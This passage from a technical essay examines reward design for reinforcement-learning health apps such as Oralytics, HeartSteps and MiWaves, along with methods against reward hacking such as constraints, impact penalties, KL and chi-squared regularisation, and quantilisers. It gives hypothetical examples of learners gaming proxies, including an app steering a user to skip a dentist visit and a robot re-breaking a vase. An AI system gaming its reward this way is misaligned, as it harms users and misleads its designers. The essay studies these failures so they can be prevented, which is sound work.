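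For Oralytics, a designer might set Φ = −100 × Ā. With γ = 1, a prompt raises Ā by 0.11, which immediately lowers the reward by 11 points. The program regains those points over the following week as the prompt's weight in Ā falls to zero. Points lost to the actual penalty are never restored, so a program that sent ten prompts with a penalty of 80 each would lose 800 points even if the person's brushing never suffered.

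A bandit ignores the later refunds, so shaping would still make it send fewer prompts. If the potential were exactly V*, the bandit would choose the same actions as a program that planned ahead, because its immediate reward would include the Bellman equation's future-value term.

Nobody knows V*, so the potential has to be guessed. If the guess is wrong, the guarantee holds only for learners that add up later rewards, which a bandit does not do. The Oralytics team would therefore have replaced a guessed penalty with a guessed potential. As a safeguard, they judge the program by Q rather than by the training reward.

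### Limits on what the penalty can do

The Bellman argument assumes that the program can learn the penalty exactly and act on it freely. The formulas in the published design suggest that it can do neither, but this is an inference, not a measured result.

Oralytics uses a linear model to estimate how much reward a prompt adds:

gain = β₀ + β₁ × evening + β₂ × B̄ + β₃ × Ā + β₄ × opened app.

The program learns the β values from the data, after rescaling B̄ and Ā. But the penalty jumps at its thresholds, and the ξ₁ penalty applies only when B̄ and Ā are both high. A sum of separate effects can't reproduce that joint condition. The table compares the deployed ξ₁ penalty with the closest linear fit, assuming four equally common kinds of session.

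| Recent brushing, B̄ | Recent prompts, Ā | Actual penalty | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 | 0 | −20 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0 | 20 |
| 130 | 0.3 | 0 | 20 |
| 130 | 0.6 | 80 | 60 |

The model would subtract 20 points for prompting a poor brusher with an Ā of 0.6, although the formula subtracts nothing. If the prompt added 10 seconds of brushing, the program would wrongly favour not prompting someone who needs help. The approximation may also do some good, because people probably tire of prompts gradually, and a penalty that rises steadily with Ā may be closer to the truth than a sudden jump.

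The designers could have avoided this problem because they have an exact formula for C. The program could learn only how prompts affect brushing, then subtract C when it makes each decision. HeartSteps handles delayed harm in roughly this way.

The penalty also would not have affected which prompts people received at first. The team built the program's starting estimates from the pilot's brushing scores, without subtracting any penalty, and the program relied on those estimates until the first weekly update after the 15th participant had started. The team expected this to take about five weeks.

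Even a program that had learned the penalty perfectly could act on it only within limits. Oralytics keeps the probability of sending a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, partly so that researchers can analyse the trial afterwards. A person can therefore expect between 28 and 112 prompts over 140 decisions, whatever the penalty. Between the two probability limits, the probability changes quickly around the break-even point. If the program were certain of its estimates, a net gain of 10 seconds would put the probability at about 0.79. A net loss of 10 seconds would put it at about 0.20, and a net loss of 100 seconds would hardly lower it further.

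The upper limit also prevents some of the frequent sending that the penalty is meant to discourage. If a program always sends with probability 0.8, Ā will exceed 0.8 only about half the time. At a probability of 0.5, it will do so between 1% and 2% of the time, so the ξ₂ penalty would almost never apply.

The penalty has least influence over people who stop using the app. A phone can receive new decisions only when its owner opens the app, so each time the program sends a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. For the first two weeks, the schedule uses the person's last known brushing average. After that, the probability of a prompt is fixed at 0.5. Someone who stopped opening the app because they were sick of prompts could therefore have their probability of getting one rise from 0.2 to 0.5. This may have been rare, because staff were supposed to text anyone who had not opened the app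 for five days and phone them after another five.

### Estimating the delayed cost in HeartSteps

The HeartSteps team could estimate the delayed cost because their first study, unlike the two early brushing studies, had sent suggestions. In the design that Liao and colleagues describe for the second HeartSteps trial, the program tracks a "dosage", X, which measures how many suggestions a person has had recently:

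X(next) = 0.95 × X(now) + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision, and 0.95 × X(now) if it has not.

Dosage also counts separate messages that encourage people to break up long periods of sitting. Dosage can't exceed 20, and each suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. The researchers tried several rates of decay on data from the first study. Dosage had a statistically significant influence on the effect of suggestions when the decay was slow, and they chose a decay factor of 0.95.

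The program then sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that

immediate gain > η(X),

kept between 0.1 and 0.8. If η is set to zero, this becomes an ordinary bandit. The delayed cost is

η(X) = γ(H(X, no suggestion) − H(X, suggestion)),

where H is the total reward the program expects after the present decision. To estimate H from little data, Liao and colleagues assume that a suggestion affects the future only through dosage. Their model treats everything else, such as the weather and the person's location, as a fresh random draw at each decision. The program then has to work out only how rewards depend on one number, and it solves the Bellman equation for this small model every night.

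An invented example shows how the cost builds up. Suppose each unit of dosage lowers the reward, the logarithm of the step count, by 0.01 at every later decision. A suggestion adds one unit, which then decays by 5% each time. With γ = 0.9,

η = 0.9 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.062.

The suggestion is worth sending only if it raises the person's steps over the next half-hour by more than about 6%. A higher γ gives later harm more weight, so the required gain is larger.

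This delayed cost has no sudden thresholds, and the formula allows it to be negative if the data show that suggestions help later on. However, it can miss some delayed benefits. Suppose suggestions gradually make someone more active, and people who were active yesterday tend to walk more today. The model treats yesterday's steps as unrelated to past suggestions, so the delayed cost can reflect this benefit only through dosage. Another limitation, noted by Trella and colleagues, is that the cost depends only on past suggestions and not on how well the person has been doing. The Oralytics penalty depends on both.

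Accounts of the deployed version differ slightly. Liao and colleagues planned to blend the estimate from the first study with a new one each night. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program used in the second and third trials took its estimate of future rewards from the first study alone. Using only the first study would make the estimate more stable but possibly less accurate, because its participants were healthy sedentary adults and those in the later trials had raised blood pressure.

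### Learning the delayed harm during the study

Newer designs try to learn delayed effects while running. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) tests one such design in a simulation of HeartSteps. The action that may do harm is asking the user for a measurement, which gives the program information but can lower the next reward.

When the harm was minimal, the learner at first earned less reward than a program that never asked for measurements. As it learned about the harm, its total reward began to grow faster than the other program's, but the other program still did best. When the harm was somewhat larger and activity suggestions had a small or medium benefit, the learner did significantly better than the alternatives. Learning a delayed effect can therefore improve results, but the poor start is a serious drawback in a trial with only 140 decisions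 per person. A reasonable guess at the penalty lets a program allow for the harm before it has enough data to measure it.

Gazi and colleagues describe another approach, which the HeartSteps team is exploring for a fifth trial. The researchers draw a diagram of which variables they think influence which others, so that the program has fewer relationships to learn. An early version includes each person's daily engagement with the app and daily commitment to being active. If suggestions are wearing someone out, a fall in engagement might show it within days, whereas the Oralytics penalty is based on the assumption that harm occurs once Ā passes a threshold.

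A wrong diagram could mislead the program, and Gazi and colleagues acknowledge that it is a strong assumption that the diagram is perfectly specified. They know of no real-world deployment in which a program has explicitly used such a diagram to learn more efficiently from its users.

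## Did the penalised reward work in simulation and in patients?

In simulation, a program trained on the penalised reward got simulated users to brush slightly more than one trained on brushing quality itself. However, the simulation favours the penalty because it assumes that people tire of prompts at exactly the thresholds where the penalty begins. The first clinical trial could not test the penalty's effect in patients, because every participant used the same penalised program.

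### How the simulator works

Trella and colleagues built the simulator for their 2022 reward design from the records of 13 people who had used the sensor toothbrush without receiving any prompts. They fitted a separate model to each person. One part predicts the chance that the person skips a session, and the other predicts how long they brush if they don't. Both depend on the time of day, the day of the week, recent brushing and how far the study has progressed.

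The records could not show how people respond to prompts, so the team had to assume that a prompt affects brushing about as much as an ordinary influence, such as the time of day. They drew a different effect for each simulated person and set any negative effect to zero, so a prompt could never shorten the brushing session right after it.

The prompt effects built into the simulation were large. For a typical simulated person on a weekday morning halfway through the study, who brushed an average amount the day before, a prompt roughly halves the odds of skipping a brushing session and makes the session about 25% longer if it happens. Someone who normally skips 48% of sessions would skip about 31% after a prompt, and their expected brushing time would rise by two-thirds.

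To simulate habituation, the team multiplied the effect of later prompts by 0, 0.5 or 0.8 once a person had received too many. With a multiplier of 0.5, a prompt that normally adds 20 seconds would then add about 10. The simulator checks again a week later, and the effect falls to about 5 seconds if the person is still receiving too many prompts, or returns to 20 if not. With a multiplier of 0, prompts have no effect until the person recovers.

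### Zero penalty came last

The team ran 100 simulated studies for each pair of penalty weights, each with 72 people and 140 decisions per person. They compared the weights on brushing quality, both on average and for the person at the 25th percentile, because a version that does well on average might still work poorly for the people who brush least. Using both measures at each of three habituation multipliers gave six comparisons.

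A penalty of zero did worst in all six, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The best weights depended on how strongly people habituated. Higher weights did better when prompts lost all their effect, but when prompts kept 80% of their effect, the best value of ξ₁, the extra penalty for prompting good brushers, was zero, because the additional prompts did more good than the habituation did harm. Zero was also the best ξ₁ for people at the 25th percentile, who almost never brushed well enough for that penalty to apply. The team chose 100 for both weights as a compromise.

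### A gain of a few seconds at most

The 2024 design document by Trella and colleagues describes a larger set of simulations, based on 31 people's records. The team assumed much smaller prompt effects this time, roughly 8 to 19 extra seconds in an average session. They also assumed that prompts help less as the study goes on, and less for people who brushed well the day before. They tested 12 settings, which combined the three habituation multipliers, two sizes of prompt effect, and brushing habits that could or could not drift over the 70 days.

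In each setting, they tried 100 pairs of weights, each weight ranging from 0 to 180 in steps of 20, and showed the results as a coloured grid. The table gives the range of each colour scale for average brushing quality, in seconds per session, counting skipped sessions as zero.

| Setting | Multiplier 0 | Multiplier 0.5 | Multiplier 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger effects, no drift | 69.0 to 72.0 | 70.0 to 73.0 | 73.5 to 75.5 |
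| Larger effects, drift | 67.0 to 69.0 | 68.0 to 70.5 | 70.75 to 72.5 |
| Smaller effects, no drift | 64.4 to 65.6 | 65.2 to 66.4 | 65.75 to 67.75 |
| Smaller effects, drift | 63.2 to 64.4 | 64.0 to 65.2 | 64.8 to 66.4 |

The ranges are between 1.2 and 3 seconds wide. Each runs from the worst to the best of the 100 pairs, so its width is roughly the most that any penalty could have gained over no penalty. These widths are about 2% to 4% of average brushing, or three to seven minutes in total over ten weeks.

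It is unclear how much of even this difference is real. In the team's other simulations of the same 12 settings, average brushing had a standard error of nearly half a second. If the team had drawn new simulated people for each pair of weights, chance alone would typically spread 100 results over more than 2 seconds. Several of the ranges are narrower than that, so the team probably reused the same people. That would make comparisons between weights more precise than the standard errors suggest.

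The exact weights made little difference. With all other design choices the same, lowering them from 100 and 100 to the deployed 80 and 40 changed average brushing by less than 0.6 seconds in every setting. The team could therefore lower the weights after the pilot with almost no loss of simulated brushing.

### The simulator shares the penalty's assumptions

The penalty applies when a good brusher has been prompted at about half of recent sessions, or anyone at four-fifths of them, and the simulator makes prompts start to lose their effect under the same two conditions. The penalised reward therefore gives a program a signal exactly when the simulated harm begins, which a reward based on brushing quality does not. The simulations show that the penalty helps if the designers are right about when people tire of prompts, but provide no evidence that they are.

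Unlike the simulated people, real people might tire of prompts gradually, or start to tire after receiving them at only three sessions in ten. In either case, the penalty would come too late to prevent some of the harm. Real people might also take longer than a week to recover, or delete the app, which no simulated person can do.

Some people might never tire of prompts. If each prompt always adds 10 seconds to such a person's session, and the penalty lowers the chance of sending one from 0.8 to 0.2, they lose an average of 6 seconds per session while the penalty applies. That is twice the widest range in the table. The team did not simulate people like this. The mildest habituation they tried reduced a prompt's effect by a fifth, and even then the best ξ₁ for average brushing in 2022 was zero.

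The team guarded against a similar problem elsewhere by giving the learner a different set of facts about each person from the set the simulator used to generate brushing. This checked whether the learner could cope with an inaccurate model. They could have tested the penalty in the same way, by simulating people who tire of prompts at other thresholds or for other reasons. The penalty would be much more convincing if it still did better than no penalty in those simulations.

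### What the trial could test

The first trial had 79 participants, but an engineering fault caused seven participants' data to be saved incorrectly, leaving 72 for analysis. All participants received the app and the penalised program, so the trial had no group with an unpenalised program for comparison.

The trial can still show whether prompts work, because the program decided at random whether to send each one. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes the main analysis as estimating how sending a prompt, compared with not sending one, affects the brushing that follows. Trella and colleagues' paper on the deployed algorithm leaves this analysis for later and does not give the effect in seconds.

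The penalty stands for possible harm to later sessions, so an estimate of a prompt's immediate effect would not be enough to judge it. Researchers would need to compare the effect of a prompt on people who had recently received few prompts with its effect on people who had recently received many. A much smaller effect in the second group would be some evidence of that harm. Many prompts arrived after the person had already brushed, which would make any such difference harder to detect.

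### Did the algorithm learn?

Trella and colleagues did examine whether the program learned when prompts were worth sending. For a given situation s, they followed this quantity from one weekly update to the next:

standardised advantage = μᵀf(s) / √(f(s)ᵀΣf(s)).

Here f(s) lists features of the situation, such as the time of day and recent brushing. μ contains the program's estimates of how each feature changes the benefit of a prompt, and Σ describes the uncertainty in those estimates. The fraction divides the extra reward the program expects from sending a prompt by the standard deviation of that estimate, so a value of 2 means the expected extra reward is twice its standard deviation.

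This number can rise by luck, because the program's random choices determine which data it collects. So the team built a new simulator from the 72 participants' data, in which a prompt made no difference in the situation under study, and ran the whole trial in it 500 times. If the real program's estimates moved well away from the simulated ones, the learning was probably real.

They did this for 16 situations and highlighted three.

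| Time of day | Recent brushing | Recent prompts | Opened app the day before | Program's estimate | Probably real? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% of sessions | No | Prompt helps | Yes |
| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% of sessions | Yes | Prompt does not help | Yes |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% of sessions | No | Prompt helps | No |

In the second row's situation, the program learned that a prompt did not help, although it had started with an estimate of a 53-second gain from prompting anyone who had opened the app the day before. The pilot estimates that the team had partly set aside fit this result better, because they added up to a small loss for a similar session.

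The results are good evidence that the program learned something from noisy data. However, one or two of the 16 situations might look unusual by chance, and the situations are not independent tests because the program uses the same five coefficients for all of them. The program also learned from the penalised reward, so it did not directly estimate extra brushing.

The analysis also provides very little evidence about the penalty, which can apply only when the person has received prompts at more than 50% of sessions. In all 16 situations, the person had recently brushed for 28 or 100 seconds on average and had received prompts at 20% or 45% of sessions, so the penalty never applied.

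These values are the first and third quartiles of the trial data, which suggests that the penalty rarely applied. The recent prompt rate was no higher than roughly 45% for about three-quarters of the data, so the penalty could have affected at most about a quarter of decisions. The part aimed at good brushers must have applied even less often, because it also requires average brushing above 111 seconds. The penalty may have kept prompt rates down, but they could also have stayed low without it, because the program sends prompts only about a third of the time when it expects no gain. Either way, the trial produced little data on people who received many prompts, in whom habituation should be easiest to see.

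The new simulator could help to settle this, because it is based on people who did receive prompts. The team used it to compare pooling everyone's data (69.7 seconds per session) with learning separately for each person (69.4 seconds). They do not report a similar comparison with and without the penalty.

### Alarms and breakdowns

A software fault could do more harm than a badly chosen penalty, for example by sending someone far too many prompts. The team therefore set up automatic email alerts for when a person had received too few prompts in a week, or the maximum number. Other alerts covered faults in choosing prompts, updating the program and saving data. Staff also checked every day how many prompts each person had received.

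In *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) sort problems into three levels. Red problems affect participants' experience or make the data less useful to science, and need immediate attention. Yellow problems stop the program from learning or from tailoring its decisions to each person. Green problems need only a written record, so that analysts can account for them later. Sending too many prompts counts as red, and the team can't always prevent it because they know the weekly total only when the week is over.

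The team also prepared a fallback for each type of failure, so that people would still get prompts and the program would not learn from bad data. Trella and colleagues list the faults that affected the program during the trial.

| Fault | Days | People affected per day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program unavailable | 4 | 23 or 24 | Phones used the last schedule they had received |
| Program could not read its database | 3 | 1 to 5 | Program sent each prompt with probability 0.5 |
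| Program could not get app data | 8 | 1 | Program stored the affected data but did not learn from them |

These fallbacks kept the trial running without improvised changes to the program, which would have made the trial harder to repeat, but seven people's data were still lost. The alarms also could not detect a poorly designed reward, because a program whose penalty began at the wrong threshold would still send a normal number of prompts, save its data correctly and update every Sunday.

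### The second trial

The second Oralytics trial (NCT07167875) is under way, with a control group and a planned enrolment of 230 people. Its main outcome is brushing, so it could show that the app improves brushing without showing that it prevents disease.

The trial won't show whether the penalty works either. Because the program now sends prompts at a fixed rate, a penalty can no longer reduce their number. If people in the app group brush better than the control group, the reason could be the prompts, their timing or other parts of the app.

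### MiWaves

MiWaves, an app that aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25, uses a reward that is further from its goal. Its trial ran from March to May 2024, and each of the 122 participants took part for 30 days. Twice a day, a program similar to the one in Oralytics decided whether to send a message with a strategy for changing behaviour, such as finding activities that don't involve cannabis. The program updated its policy every day.

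The MiWaves reward is based on how much people engage with the app and its suggestions, on the assumption that people who engage more will use less cannabis. The MiWaves team could easily record engagement directly, while the Oralytics team relied on an outside company for brushing data. But using an app reduces cannabis use only if the app's advice works, whereas brushing cleans teeth regardless of why people do it.

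Suppose one person fills in every questionnaire but uses as much cannabis as before, while another gives up cannabis and stops opening the app. The program receives a high reward for the first person and a low one for the second, so it would favour the kinds of decisions that came before the first person's behaviour, even though only the second person achieved the app's goal.

The program receives people's reports of recent cannabis use as information about their situation, but it gets no reward when reported use falls. Rewarding lower reported use would bring the measure closer to the goal, but the program might then learn to send messages that lead people to under-report.

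As in Oralytics, everyone in the MiWaves trial received the app, so a fall in cannabis use over the 30 days might have happened without it. Because the timing of messages was chosen at random, researchers can better test whether messages increased engagement and reduced the cannabis use that people reported afterwards. If engagement rose but cannabis use stayed the same, that would be a reason to doubt the reward, although 30 days may be too short for a change in use to appear.

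## When do constraints and other limits work better than a penalty?

A constraint works better than a penalty when designers know how much harm they will accept but not how much benefit would make up for it. If even one case of a harm is unacceptable, they should forbid the actions that cause it. If they can't list the possible harms in advance, they can limit how far the learner moves from a policy they already trust.

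### Buying side effects

Suppose a program chooses one of three doses of a painkiller for a clinic's patients. Its reward is the total points of pain relief on a questionnaire, minus 50 for each serious side effect. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 patients.

| Dose | Pain relief | Serious side effects | Reward | Reward if relief scores rise by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 2 | 900 | 1,100 |
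| Medium | 1,400 | 5 | 1,150 | 1,430 |
| High | 1,700 | 12 | 1,100 | 1,440 |

The program at first chooses the medium dose, because the high dose adds 43 points of relief for each extra serious side effect, which is less than the penalty of 50. Then the clinic switches to a questionnaire that gives scores 20% higher for the same relief. The high dose now adds 51 points for each extra side effect, so the program chooses it, and seven more people in every thousand have a serious side effect, although neither the drug nor the patients have changed.

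A penalty of 100 would prevent this, but a large enough gain in relief would outweigh that too. This is how a penalty should work if the designers know the right exchange rate between relief and side effects, because better pain relief may justify some extra risk. In practice they often find it easier to set a maximum, such as five serious side effects per thousand patients.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

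The designers can write that limit into the problem:

maximise J(π) subject to H(π) ≤ d.

J(π) is the expected reward of policy π, H(π) is its expected harm, and d is the limit. A standard way to solve this is to give the learner the reward

J(π) − λ(H(π) − d),

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary penalty. The difference is that the algorithm changes λ during training:

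new λ = max(0, λ + η(H(π) − d)).

λ rises when harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it, and the step size η sets how fast. With the new questionnaire, a limit of 5, a starting λ of 50 and η = 1, the program first chooses the high dose. This dose causes seven more side effects than the limit allows, so λ rises to 57. The high dose is now worth less than the medium dose, so the program switches to the medium dose, which meets the limit exactly. The designers never had to work out how many points of relief a side effect is worth.

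A constraint can also produce policies that are never the single best choice under a fixed penalty. If the limit is 4, the best policy gives two-thirds of patients the medium dose and the rest the low dose. With the new questionnaire, a penalty of 160 makes the two doses equally good, so this mix scores no better than giving everyone the medium dose. With a lower penalty the learner chooses a policy that does too much harm, and with a higher one it gives everyone the low dose.

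With this method, the program may exceed the limit while λ is still rising, which matters if it learns on real patients. The method also needs a good estimate of H(π), but a clinic that has treated 200 people would expect only one serious side effect at the limit, which is too few to estimate it well. *Correlated Proxies* adds that constraints move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. A program can also stay within its limit on side effects while raising pain scores in some way that doesn't relieve pain.

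### Actions to forbid outright

A limit on average harm can permit severe harm to a few people. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 patients are allergic to the painkiller, and three would react severely. If the low dose causes two serious side effects among the other 990, the total is five, so the program can give the drug to all ten allergic patients and stay within the limit.

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) warns that limits on expected harm may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that rules about individual actions and clinicians with the authority to intervene may also be needed. Zhao also argues that designers should not express hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because a learner can accept the penalty in exchange for other rewards.

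The effect of a large penalty also depends on the program's estimate of the risk. If doctors have always avoided giving the drug to allergic patients, the records may contain no reactions at all. The program could then estimate the risk as zero, and even a penalty of a million points wouldn't affect its choice. Excluding the drug for allergic patients removes it from the program's options, whatever the estimated risk.

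Exclusions can't protect someone whose allergy is missing from the record, and they are too rigid for the rare patient who needs the drug despite the risk. Those rare cases are a reason to let a clinician, but not the learner, override the rule.

### Penalties for side effects nobody listed

Designers can't list every harm, so some researchers have tried to penalise large changes to the world in general. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It measures how much harder an action makes it to reach other situations, compared with a baseline:

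penalty = average over situations s of max(0, ease of reaching s from the baseline − ease of reaching s from now).

Pulling out a tooth gets a large penalty because no later action can bring the tooth back. Cleaning it gets almost none.

Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed soon afterwards, considers goals instead of situations. The designer picks a set of other goals, which can be random, and the learner estimates how well it could achieve each of them after acting and after doing nothing:

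penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(s, action) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

Qᵢ(s, action) is how well the learner could do at goal i if it took the action in situation s. In this invented example, a dental program has two goals.

| Action | Chew with the tooth | Fit a crown later | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Fill the tooth | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Pull the tooth | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

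The penalty ranks the actions sensibly, but it counts the improvement from the filling as a side effect. Relative reachability would not count it, because it only counts losses.

If the penalty has too much weight, the learner's safest course is to do nothing. If the baseline is the starting situation, the learner also has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. For example, removing a rotten tooth is irreversible, so a dental app could lower its penalty by persuading its user to skip the dentist appointment.

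Designers could instead compare the present with what would have happened if the learner had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a change and incurs a penalty. The robot can avoid the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Similarly, an app that helped somebody form a brushing habit could reduce its penalty by getting them to give up the habit.

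A third baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. This removes the learner's incentive to undo earlier good work, but also any incentive to repair earlier damage. The designer must also predict what would follow from acting and from doing nothing in order to catch delayed effects.

Researchers have tested these penalties mainly in small grid worlds, though they have also tested attainable utility preservation in a larger game. Medicine is harder because doing nothing is often dangerous. An antibiotic that saves someone with sepsis greatly changes what they can do afterwards, and attainable utility preservation would penalise that change.

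### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer with a reasonably safe policy can limit how far training moves the learner away from it. The usual objective for language models is to maximise

E[R] − β × KL(π‖π₀).

R is the proxy reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's actions, of log(π/π₀). When each decision stands alone, the best policy has a simple form:

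π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × e^(R(a)/β).

Suppose an app starts by sending prompts half the time, and the sensor records 10 extra seconds of brushing after each one. The best probability of sending a prompt is 0.73 with β = 10 and 0.62 with β = 20. The designer needs to know only that the starting policy was acceptable, not what might go wrong with more prompts.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail when the proxy's errors have heavy tails. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the errors are independent of true quality, those policies may be no better than the learner's starting policy.

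For example, suppose a language model gives a certain useless answer one time in a million, and the proxy mistakenly scores it 10,000 points. A policy that gives this answer one time in a thousand raises the average score by about 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, because the policy behaves as before in the other 999 cases. A rarer answer with a larger scoring error can raise the average more with a smaller KL divergence. If the model gives an answer one time in a trillion and the proxy scores it 10 million, giving it one time in 100,000 adds about 100 points with a KL divergence of 0.00015.

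The true outcome hardly changes in this example, so the training is wasted but not very harmful. It would be worse if the useless answer were dangerous medical advice, because one person in a thousand would receive it. With light-tailed, independent errors, extreme scores are too rare for the learner to benefit from seeking them, and a learner with a KL penalty improves the true outcome. Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tails in the two reward models they checked.

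### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy because, under ordinary behaviour, it goes up and down with the thing they want. The paper calls a proxy r-correlated if it has a correlation of r with the true reward, where r is above zero, across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

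This definition sets no limit on how badly the proxy can fail in situations the base policy never reaches. In the made-up brushing example, brushing time and benefit had a correlation of 0.99 between 60 and 120 seconds, but the benefit was zero at 300 seconds.

The researchers prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy differs from the base policy. It is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 over the pairs of situation and action that occur under the new policy, where μ is how often each pair occurs under the new policy and μ₀ is how often it occurs under the base policy.

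If r is 0.8, the proxy rises by 0.9 standard deviations, and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If r is 0.3, the same proxy gain doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true reward. The formula also gives no guarantee for a policy that reaches situations the base policy never does, such as 300 seconds of brushing.

The researchers therefore train the learner to maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ². This differs from the usual KL penalty in two ways. Firstly, χ² reacts much more strongly to rare actions. For the one-in-a-million answer above, the KL divergence was 0.006, but χ² is about 1. For the one-in-a-trillion answer, χ² is about 100. (The proof still needs the rewards to have finite variances, which rules out the most extreme heavy tails.)

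Second, the new penalty compares the situations the two policies lead to as well as their actions, which matters when small changes build up. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, in which a program monitors blood glucose and decides how much insulin to give. The true reward reflects the patient's health, but the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range.

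The table shows the median true reward from five training runs, in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

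The penalties on actions alone prevented disaster but did no better than the base policy. Penalties that also compared situations achieved most of the improvement seen with training on the true reward. Using KL or χ² made little difference here, so most of the benefit came from comparing situations.

Penalties helped less in a simulated pandemic, where a program set the level of lockdown restrictions and its proxy reward left out the political cost. The true reward was −12.3 for the base policy and −29.6 for a policy trained without a penalty. The policy trained with the best penalty avoided reward hacking and scored −10.2, but it missed most of the possible gain, since training on the true reward gave −2.7.

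These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty. A designer with access to the true reward could train on it directly. The method also uses a second network to compare situations under the two policies, so it needs records of what the new policy does. Collecting them is harmless in a simulator, but in a clinic some patients would have to be treated under the new policy first.

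The distinction between actions and situations disappears when a chatbot gives one answer to each question and the exchange ends. In that setting, the model scored 16.9 with the χ² penalty and 16.8 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.4 before training and 9.2 after training with no penalty. These scores came from a larger reward model used in place of the true reward.

### Preparing for the worst reward

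Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go a step further. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy and train the learner to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They show that this is the same as maximising

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²),

where G is the proxy gain in standard deviations. In the example with r = 0.8, G = 0.9 and χ² = 1, this guarantees a true gain of 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.375 from the earlier formula.

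In the glucose simulator, the new method scored −48.2 on the true reward, only slightly better than the earlier method (−49.7) and a version of the earlier method with a better-trained second network (−48.3). The reference policy, which plays the same part as the base policy, scored −79.7. Under the worst reward with a correlation of 0.9, the new method did much better, scoring −1.7 against −27.5 for the earlier method and −8.8 for the better-trained version. But the new method trains for that score, so some advantage was likely.

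The designer still has to guess r. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9, and some of their results are below.

| Assumed r | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (thousands) | −169.3 | −118.3 | −125.1 | −95.9 | −51.7 | −33.3 | −48.2 |
| Worst-case score | −318 | −139 | −126 | −85 | −19 | −11 | −1.7 |

When r was 0.6 or lower, the trained policy did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under both papers' definition. This is surprising, because a low r should produce a cautious policy. Copying the reference policy would give a worst-case score of exactly 0, better than every score in the table, so the training failed to find the policy with the best worst-case score. One possible cause is the second network, which the researchers acknowledge may miss rare situations.

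They used the worst-case score to choose r = 0.9, so they didn't need the true reward. But each score assumes its own value of r, and a higher r gives a less pessimistic score for a policy that raises the proxy.

They also suggest measuring the true reward in a sample of cases and estimating r from that. With 50 cases and an estimate of 0.7, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.82. In the glucose simulator, that range includes both values that led to reward hacking and the value that gave the best policy.

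The method has been tested in five simulations, one of them with a language model. In the language model test, it raised the true reward from 16.0 to 16.3, compared with 16.5 for the earlier method.

### Distrusting uncertain rewards

Another approach is to reduce a reward when there are signs that it is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses two signs: disagreement among models that estimate an action's value, and disagreement among the people who rate the action.

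Suppose five models predict how many seconds of brushing a prompt will add. For one prompt they predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21, and for another 5, 5, 10, 45 and 60. The second prompt has the higher average, 25 against 20, but a learner that lowers its estimates when the models disagree would choose the first.

The approach assumes that rewards are most wrong where models or raters disagree most. This is plausible for unfamiliar situations but fails when the models or raters all make the same mistake. If people leave a toothbrush running on the edge of the sink, five models trained on the toothbrush's sensor data will all count it as brushing.

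Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking than other methods. The tests used grid worlds, simulated walking robots and simulated human raters. These conditions differ greatly from those of a health app, where real raters may share the same blind spots. Liu and colleagues also tried combining several reward models in their language-model test, but the true reward rose only from 16.0 to 16.1.

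### Quantilisers

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. The designer supplies a base policy and a fraction q. The quantiliser ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among them with the same relative probabilities as the base policy.

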